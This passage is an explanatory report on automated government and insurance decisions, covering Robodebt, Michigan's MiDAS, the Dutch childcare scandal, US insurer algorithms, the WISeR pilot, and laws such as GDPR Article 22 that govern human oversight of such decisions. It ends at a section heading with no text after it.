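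Under the second settlement, people who repaid money they didn't owe can take A$1,750 without giving evidence of harm. Some others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments, and mid-2028 as the start of payments after individual assessments.

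Victims had to register for the new payments, and about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). One objector told the court that the first settlement had not required registration, and that many disadvantaged people would not realise they now had to act. The same article reports that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

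### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan used software to accuse unemployed people of fraud, which requires an intention to deceive as well as an overpayment. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), worked. When an employer's records did not match a claim, the system sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, including whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within 10 days, the system found that she had committed fraud. It could also spread her pay evenly over weeks in which she had not worked, the same error as in Robodebt.

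Many of these questions went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given proper notice in 2014, so people missed the deadline to appeal. One woman, whom the state later cleared, told Northern Express that she had simply received a bill for almost $9,000.

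State law set penalties of 400 percent, according to the Associated Press (2017). A person with a $1,000 overpayment could therefore owe $5,000.

The agency later reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published several error rates.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
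| Final review: started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93 percent comes from the first review. By then, the agency had examined fewer than half of the 53,633 cases its software had flagged, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The other two figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They are the better guide because the final review covered every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

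The 85 percent is an error rate for findings of fraud, not overpayment. In most of the reversed cases, the agency still decided that it had overpaid the person, but that the person had not meant to cheat. In others, it discovered that the person had not earned the reported wages during the weeks of the claim.

The investigators handled different cases from those the computer decided alone, so we can't conclude that they cut the error rate by half. The investigators' 44 percent error rate is still very high for accusations of fraud. Automation bias may have affected them, because the computer had already flagged their cases as possible fraud.

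The state refunded about $20.8 million after the reviews. The Associated Press reported that employees were making all fraud findings by May 2017. When it settled one lawsuit that year, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said it would continue to delay collection while an appeal was pending.

Another lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took much longer. Claimants filed it in 2015, and the state argued that they could not sue it for damages. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could, because the agency had allegedly taken their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

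### The Dutch childcare scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped choose whom to investigate but did not decide who owed money. The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance, used a model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. Two families with otherwise identical applications could therefore have different chances of being investigated.

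The recovery rules determined how much a family had to repay after an investigation. Until 2019, officials and the highest administrative court treated the allowance as all or nothing, so a parent who lacked proof of payment for a small part of her childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's allowance.

A made-up example separates the two effects. Suppose the model selects 10 percent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 5 percent of those with it, and one in five selected parents in each group cannot account for €300 of a €9,000 allowance. If the authority recovers only the €300, the average loss across all applicants is €6 in the first group and €3 in the second. If it recovers the full €9,000, the averages are €180 and €90. The model makes the first group's average loss twice the second's, while full recovery makes both groups' losses 30 times as large.

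A fairer model would not have protected every family. Officials investigated many parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used, and no risk score was involved. Milder recovery rules would have helped these families too. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Whether automation was to blame

Defenders of automation can argue that these were failures of law and policy that better software would not have corrected. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done it by hand, and some did during Robodebt's 2015 trials. Australian officials concealed legal advice, Michigan's legislators set the 400 percent penalty, and Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule.

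However, legalising averaging would not have made it accurate. If the Australian Parliament had authorised the method in 2015, the woman in the example would still have received a demand for A$5,720 because of wages she earned after leaving benefits.

Automation also changed which debts were worth pursuing. When every review took an officer's time, the department had good reason to choose the strongest cases. At the officers' old pace of 20,000 files a year, reaching 433,000 people would have taken more than 20 years. Once an extra letter cost almost nothing, the department could pursue weak cases too. The Royal Commission thought the earlier manual reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money.

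Removing staff was central to the plan because the predicted savings depended on it. As a result, the department lost the employees most likely to notice that someone had been out of work for half the year. Robodebt began and lasted because of bad law and concealment, but much of its size was due to automation.

### Three checks that would have caught the errors

Testing averaging on settled cases would have exposed its fault before the department sent any letters. Officers had already settled thousands of cases using payslips and employers' records. The department could have run averaging on 1,000 of those files and counted how often it produced the right debt. Because officers had picked the most suspicious files, the department would also have needed to collect payslips from a random sample of other recipients. It instead launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilots.

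A human check before the department demanded money would also have worked, if the officer had looked for the missing fact. In the example, the officer could have asked the woman's employer which fortnights she worked. An officer who only confirmed that the software had divided A$26,000 by 26 would have approved the debt. Proper checks cost money, but if a debt is too small to justify one, it is probably not worth pursuing. The Royal Commission noted that nobody knows how many Robodebts were worth less than the cost of collecting them.

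The third check is a halt triggered by reversals. An agency could commit in advance to stop using a method if, for example, more than 20 of the first 100 tribunal decisions on it go against the agency. Robodebt would have easily exceeded that limit if its early results resembled the overall 79 percent. Appeals cannot show what share of all decisions are wrong (the next section explains why), so the agency should use the pause to audit a random sample. Someone outside the agency should be able to order the halt, because Robodebt's managers knew about the tribunal losses and carried on. When it approved the 2021 settlement, the Federal Court said the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing them, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*.

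These checks would be less useful against the Dutch model's bias, since an individual investigation can be justified even when the selection is unfair. To find that kind of bias, the tax authority would have had to investigate a random sample of applications and compare the results with the model's choices.

### Reforms since Robodebt

In October 2024, Australia replaced its tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy. The president must also tell ministers about systemic problems that appear in the tribunal's cases. The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing, and a senior panel can issue guidance that most other members must consider in similar cases.

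Kyrou believes a tribunal with these powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017, when one member ruled that averaging was unlawful. A department could still concede individual cases to avoid a ruling, as Human Services tried to do in 2019, but the president could report the pattern to ministers without waiting for a ruling.

The law also restored the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how government agencies make decisions. In May 2025, the council decided to examine how the new tribunal's rules work for social security cases. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has also carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on budget proposals and cooperation with the Ombudsman. These included requiring each new proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, and giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

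It is less clear whether the welfare system now follows the law. The Australian Greens said in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (March 2026) that an Ombudsman report had found six years of non-compliance by the two agencies that run it. This is an opposition party's summary, and it does not say the agencies have returned to Robodebt's methods.

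Most of these reforms make it harder to hide a legal problem, but they depend on someone raising it first. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also asked the government to consider publishing the rules behind automated decisions and giving an independent body the power to audit them. That body could look for wrong debts among people who never replied to a letter or lodged an appeal.

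## Health insurers' algorithms and the patient's appeal

When a US health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient can appeal, but few do. Private Medicare plans change most of the refusals that patients appeal, but these appeals can't establish how many refusals are wrong overall, just as a few hundred tribunal decisions couldn't establish how many Robodebts were wrong.

Many refusals happen through prior authorisation, in which the insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets its approval first. The doctor sends the diagnosis, notes and test results, and the insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and meets its coverage rules. Software can do much of this checking in seconds.

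A wrong automatic approval wastes money and may expose the patient to an unnecessary procedure, while a wrong denial can leave a sick person without treatment or with a bill she can't afford. Patients have a reason to appeal a denial, but nobody appeals an approval, so insurers have to find mistaken approvals themselves.

### A predicted length of stay

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, lets members choose a private Medicare Advantage plan. UnitedHealth, one of the two largest sellers of these plans, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long members' rehabilitation or nursing care will last after a hospital stay. The tool bases its estimates on the records of similar patients.

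The families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to deny coverage in violation of the patients' insurance agreements. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an earlier investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for overrides, because 1 percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours.

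Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

An estimate can be accurate on average and still be a bad reason to end someone's care. Suppose five similar patients needed 8, 12, 16, 20 and 29 days. The average is 17 days, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut off two of the five too early, one of them by 12 days.

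The court has let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations are true. In March 2026, it ordered UnitedHealth to produce, in full or in part, documents in six of seven disputed categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The families also want to represent other members, and the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until mid-September to submit expert evidence for that request. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

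### Denials signed in batches

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the procedure. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used it to reject claims in batches. They denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

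A doctor might be able to confirm in a second that two codes don't match, but she could not find out in that time whether the clinic had entered the wrong diagnosis or the patient had an unusual need for the test. If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors had the authority to change the outcome but not enough time to review the cases.

Patients sued Cigna in California, alleging that it rejected claims without the individual examination that state law requires. Cigna calls ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and argues that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company has also said that PxDx cannot stop anyone from getting care because it uses PxDx only after treatment, but a patient whose claim is rejected may still have to pay the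 bill.

In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, and he let other parts of the case proceed (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their bills. Such lawsuits often face this difficulty because patients rarely know how an insurer reached its decision.

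One named plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, both sides asked for more time. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was unlawful.

### How often appeals succeed

Official figures on appeals cover far more patients than these lawsuits do. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy research organisation KFF analyses data that private plans must submit to the government, along with the government's own data on traditional Medicare.

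| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, fiscal year 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | 260,986 |
| Requests denied, at least in part | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Reversal rate, among appealed denials | 80.7% | 28.7% |

The two programmes require approval for different services, so the table does not show which one makes better decisions. The figures also include all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved. The Medicare Advantage reversals include partial ones, such as an insurer agreeing to pay for some of the therapy sessions it had refused.

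KFF points out that a reversal may mean the insurer should have approved the request the first time, or that the doctor left out a document and supplied it later. In the second case, the patient may have needed the treatment all along, even though the reviewer was right to find the file incomplete.

Reversal rates also vary between insurers, from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene. A high rate could mean that an insurer denies too many good requests, that it readily reverses denials when a doctor objects, or that its members appeal only when they have a strong case.

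### Why reversals do not measure error

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 80. If the insurer decided the appeals correctly, 80 of the 100 appealed denials were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has checked the other 9,900.

With an 80 percent reversal rate, the share of the 10,000 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8 percent (80 denials), if all 9,900 unappealed denials were right, to 99.8 percent (9,980 denials), if they were all wrong.

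The same calculation for Medicare Advantage gives a range of about 9 to 98 percent. On appeal, insurers reversed roughly 9 percent of all denials and upheld about 2 percent. The other 88.5 percent were never appealed.

Denials that patients don't appeal may differ from those they do. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate overstates the insurer's errors. But the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, so some very bad denials could go unchallenged.

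An audit of a random sample would settle most of this uncertainty. Suppose independent doctors check 400 of the 9,900 unappealed denials and find that 60 were wrong, or 15 percent. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) = 0.035

so the error rate among unappealed denials is 15 percent, give or take 3.5 points. That implies about 1,485 wrong denials that nobody appealed. Adding the 80 that the insurer reversed gives 1,565, or about 16 percent of all denials. Appeals would then have corrected only about one wrong denial in 20.

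The auditors need to see each patient's full medical record as well as the file the insurer had. They should record separately whether the insurer misjudged the file and whether the patient needed the treatment. If most errors come from missing documents, the insurer can prevent them by asking for the documents before it denies a request. Someone other than the insurer should choose the sample, because a company that picks its own files could leave out those that make it look bad.

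### Rules on who may deny

Since 2024, a stricter federal rule has allowed private Medicare plans to use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or make sure that a service is medically necessary. Their requirements can't be more restrictive than traditional Medicare's coverage rules. Plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or another professional with relevant expertise must review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary.

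In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained how this rule applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it cannot end the care based on that prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. The guidance addresses the practice alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit, which was filed before the rule applied.

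California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers state-regulated health plans and insurers. Their software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just group data. It may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can make that decision. Insurers may still approve requests automatically, and state regulators may inspect the software.

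Other states have since adopted similar laws, but the wording differs. Texas bars companies that review requests from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Nebraska only prohibits using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial, so an insurer might argue that a quick signature from a clinician is enough. Maryland's law is close to California's. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and exercise independent judgment.

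These state laws leave out many patients. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating coverage decisions by Medicare Advantage plans, and from applying their insurance laws to employers that pay their workers' medical claims directly. The state laws also specify who can deny coverage more precisely than how carefully that person must review the case.

### Paying companies to find unnecessary care

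Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. It pays for each service, which can encourage doctors to order too many. Yaver (2026) explains this incentive in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but criticises the government's response. Average spending per use of skin substitutes, which treat serious wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

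In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). It covers selected services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed after treatment but before Medicare pays. Each state has one private company that handles the reviews, and CMS encourages these companies to use AI.

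CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Software cannot deny a request by itself, because a licensed clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. The company reviewing the request normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.

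The companies earn money from denials. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for denying a request starts from Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a percentage rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the company's final share were 10 percent, for example, it would earn $500 for denying a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it.

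CMS has tried to make wrong denials unprofitable. If a resubmission or an appeal overturns a denial, the company either isn't paid for it or has to return the payment. The company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, and it bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can cut the company's pay or remove it from the pilot.

However, an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the service and submitted a claim, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm. A patient who forgoes treatment after a denial therefore cannot appeal. If only one in 10 wrong denials ends in a reversal, the company keeps the money from the other nine unless an audit finds them. Audits need to include patients who went without treatment, because a sample of appeals would miss them.

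### What the pilot has done so far

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR in *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared patients in the six states with those elsewhere over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0 percent relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026).

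Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall. But the study cannot show whether the patients who went without the treatment needed it. It also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorisation, since a paper form could discourage doctors from making requests too.

The effect on injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to about 9 percent in the second, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The researchers suggest that the companies may have fixed early problems, doctors may have learned to meet the requirements, or both.

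Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports early figures from Texas, where the company approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a doctor's review. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved on review. These figures cover a short period in one state and, like other reversals, are ambiguous because some of the original requests may have been incomplete.

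There is stronger evidence of administrative failure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters from them in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months:

- In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for as long as 23 days.
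- In Arizona, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- In Washington, doctors complained about Virtix Health, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials.
- In Ohio, Innovaccer missed an extended deadline to open its online portal.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. The letters do not show whether any patient lost necessary care. But in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

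In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal. The pilot was still running in November, but the law funding it expires on December 11, and some members of Congress want the next spending law to end the pilot.

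### Software that may approve but not deny

WISeR and SB 1120 both let software approve a request but leave denials to a clinician. This makes sense if a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval, as in the earlier benefits example. It also gives patients with straightforward requests a quick answer. Cohere Health, which handles WISeR reviews in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care", according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a critical newsletter.

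Even so, the software affects who gets a denial, because it chooses which requests go to a clinician. It also affects how long patients wait for treatment, even when no one denies their requests. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests a day, its software approves 700, and its clinicians can review 280. The queue grows by 20 a day, so after 50 working days, 1,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than three days to reach a clinician. If a more cautious threshold lets the software approve only 650 a day, the queue reaches 1,000 in about 14 working days.

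A regulator could require an insurer to approve any request it has not answered by the deadline. The insurer would then have a reason to hire enough clinicians, but also a reason to deny doubtful requests just before the deadline, so the regulator would need to audit those denials in particular.

Automatic approvals can also increase spending. If a doctor's office learns which phrases lead the software to approve a request, it can include them whether or not they describe the patient well. Every request would then look complete, and the approval rate would rise, possibly without any improvement in care. Checking a random sample of approvals against full medical records would help the insurer determine whether the requests had improved or only their wording had.

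WISeR relaxes its checks further for doctors with good records. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) says that doctors with an average approval rate of at least 80 percent became exempt for a year from June 2026. This saves work, but a doctor could qualify after having one request in five refused. The exemption also removes the reviews that would show whether the doctor's requests had become worse.

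Requiring a clinician's signature doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. Critics of WISeR argue that busy clinicians will tend to defer to the AI, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. This could happen even if the software makes no recommendation, because a clinician who knows that it approves the clear cases may treat every request that reaches her as weak.

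An insurer can test for this by giving a second clinician a random sample of the same requests without the software's output. If clinicians deny 60 percent of requests when they see the problems the software flagged and 40 percent when they don't, the flags are influencing them. An audit of the requests on which the two clinicians disagree would show whether this influence makes decisions better or worse.

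The insurer should also mix some requests that the software has already approved into those it sends to clinicians, so that a referral is no longer a sign of a weak case. Those patients can go ahead with treatment while the clinician reviews a copy of the file, so the test does not delay anyone's care.

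## Laws that decide whether automation may be the starting point

Most laws on automated decisions allow them under certain conditions. An organisation may need a legal reason to automate, for example, or have to offer a human review afterwards. The laws differ in how much human involvement exempts a decision, which matters because an organisation can easily pay someone to approve whatever its software recommends.

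### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, the law firm TLT notes.

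Although the article calls this a right, it works as a ban. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that, according to the EU's highest court, nobody has to invoke it. An organisation can therefore break the law even if the person affected never objects. Article 22 has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.
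- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 still covers a decision that an employee has signed if that employee signs everything. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from EU data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

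### A credit score that counts as the decision

Article 22 left a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind the assessment, the agency described its method in general terms, kept the details secret, and said that lenders made the decisions.

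The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, carry out or end a contract. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

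Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the court worried that if only the bank's step counted, the agency could avoid Article 22 by calling its score preparation. The bank would then be unable to explain the score to the applicant, and the agency would not have to. After the ruling, the duties fall on the agency as well as the lender, according to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

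The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores probably does, unless its staff reach the same decisions from other evidence. The argument that staff draw strongly on a score is much weaker for a system like the Allegheny hotline, where they often override the default.

People can also ask how an automated decision came about. An Austrian customer could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. In 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Dutch data protection authority interpreted this duty strictly in a draft published in April 2026. It suggested that lawful automated decisions may be practically impossible with an opaque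 language model, according to an article on Mondaq.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed Article 22 would have listed when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That would have settled the main argument about the contract exception in businesses' favour.

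The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, appears to have removed these changes from its first compromise draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that had opposed them. The Council announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations start once the European Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The original Article 22 still applies until the two agree on a final text.

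### Britain permits most automated decisions

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision by software alone. It still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using personal data, which can be its own legitimate interests.

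In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. EU law requires the organisation to justify automating, while UK law relies more on people to challenge bad decisions. That is a weakness if people rarely object, as with denials in private Medicare plans.

Two restrictions remain on significant decisions made by software alone. An organisation may not use sensitive data for these decisions unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. It also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful basis for purposes such as preventing crime.

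The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or assess things about someone. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about which kinds of involvement are meaningful, so they could bring many more decisions under the safeguards, or take many out, without a new Act.

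### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement an automated system needs by estimating how much harm the system could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments but not private companies. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that produces a score as a percentage of the maximum. The score determines which of four levels the system falls into, with each level covering a quarter of the scale.

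| Level | Likely effects | Final decision | Peer review | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone | None | None | No special approval |
| II (26–50%) | Probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone | At least one expert source | Written guide to the system | No special approval |
| III (51–75%) | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must decide | At least one expert source | Guide and courses | Head of the department |
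| IV (76–100%) | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must decide | At least two expert sources | Guide, repeated courses and a check that staff took them | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At levels III and IV, the 2021 version of the directive that Green quotes also requires "specific human intervention points" before the final decision.

This design avoids spending staff time on decisions that do little harm. But the department scores its own system. If it earns at least 80 percent of the points for safeguards that reduce risk, the questionnaire takes 15 percent off its impact score. A system at 55 percent would then drop to level II, where no person has to make the decision.

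Officials who think errors will be easy to correct will also give a lower score. The people who ran Robodebt could have argued that a wrong debt was reversible because anyone could send in payslips. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least challenge such an answer.

### California's tests for a real reviewer

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more precisely. From 1 January 2027, its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about things such as jobs, housing, education, healthcare and financial services. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer meets three tests:

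- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision.

If a reviewer passes all three, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Otherwise, the business must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it works, and usually let them opt out. Taft points out that a business offering an opt-out will need another way to make the decision.

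A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a year and refuses 2,000. If 8 percent of applicants opt out, staff must decide 800 cases from scratch. If the business offers an appeal instead and 10 percent of refused applicants use it, staff review only 200. Many businesses will probably choose appeals, which leaves the software's decision as the default.

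Some hiring decisions and decisions about allocating work or pay are also exempt from the opt-out. But according to Mondaq, an employer loses the hiring exemption if its tool does not work for its purpose, measures something unrelated to the job, or discriminates. Even when exempt, an employer must give notice and answer requests for an explanation.

A separate California law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill in 2025, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, employers may not rely "solely" on software to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on software must have a person corroborate the result, and must tell the worker that it used the software and that someone checked the result. It may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate.

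The law doesn't define "primarily relies", but an employer that used such a system has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. Unions can waive the requirements in a collective agreement that provides other protections.

Corroboration may be a weak check, because the reviewer can use the same data as the software. Suppose a warehouse system gives a worker a low productivity score because her scanner was broken for two days. A manager who checks the scanner log will see the same data the software used. To discover the error, he has to ask her or her supervisor what happened.

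### Colorado covers advice as well as decisions

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced the state's earlier AI law and applies from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, such as one made by an employer or lender. Mondaq notes that even a careful, independent human review therefore doesn't necessarily take a system outside the law.

Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) sets out what people get in return. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person can ask to see certain data and correct mistakes in it. They can also ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that reviewing a refused $300 loan would cost more than the loan could earn. People with the least money at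 stake could then have the weakest right to a review, even when that money matters a great deal to them.

The state cannot yet enforce the law fully. In April 2026, the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against the earlier Colorado law. Under a court order agreed in that case, the state's attorney general cannot investigate or act on violations that occur before the court rules on a planned request to block enforcement, or within 14 days after that ruling. The plaintiff has 28 days to file the request after Colorado finishes its detailed rules, which were still in progress this autumn. The order does not strike down the law, so businesses still have to follow it from January.

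### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act classes many systems for hiring, public benefits and consumer credit scoring as high-risk. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

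Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to many of the same decisions.

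### One refused loan under three laws

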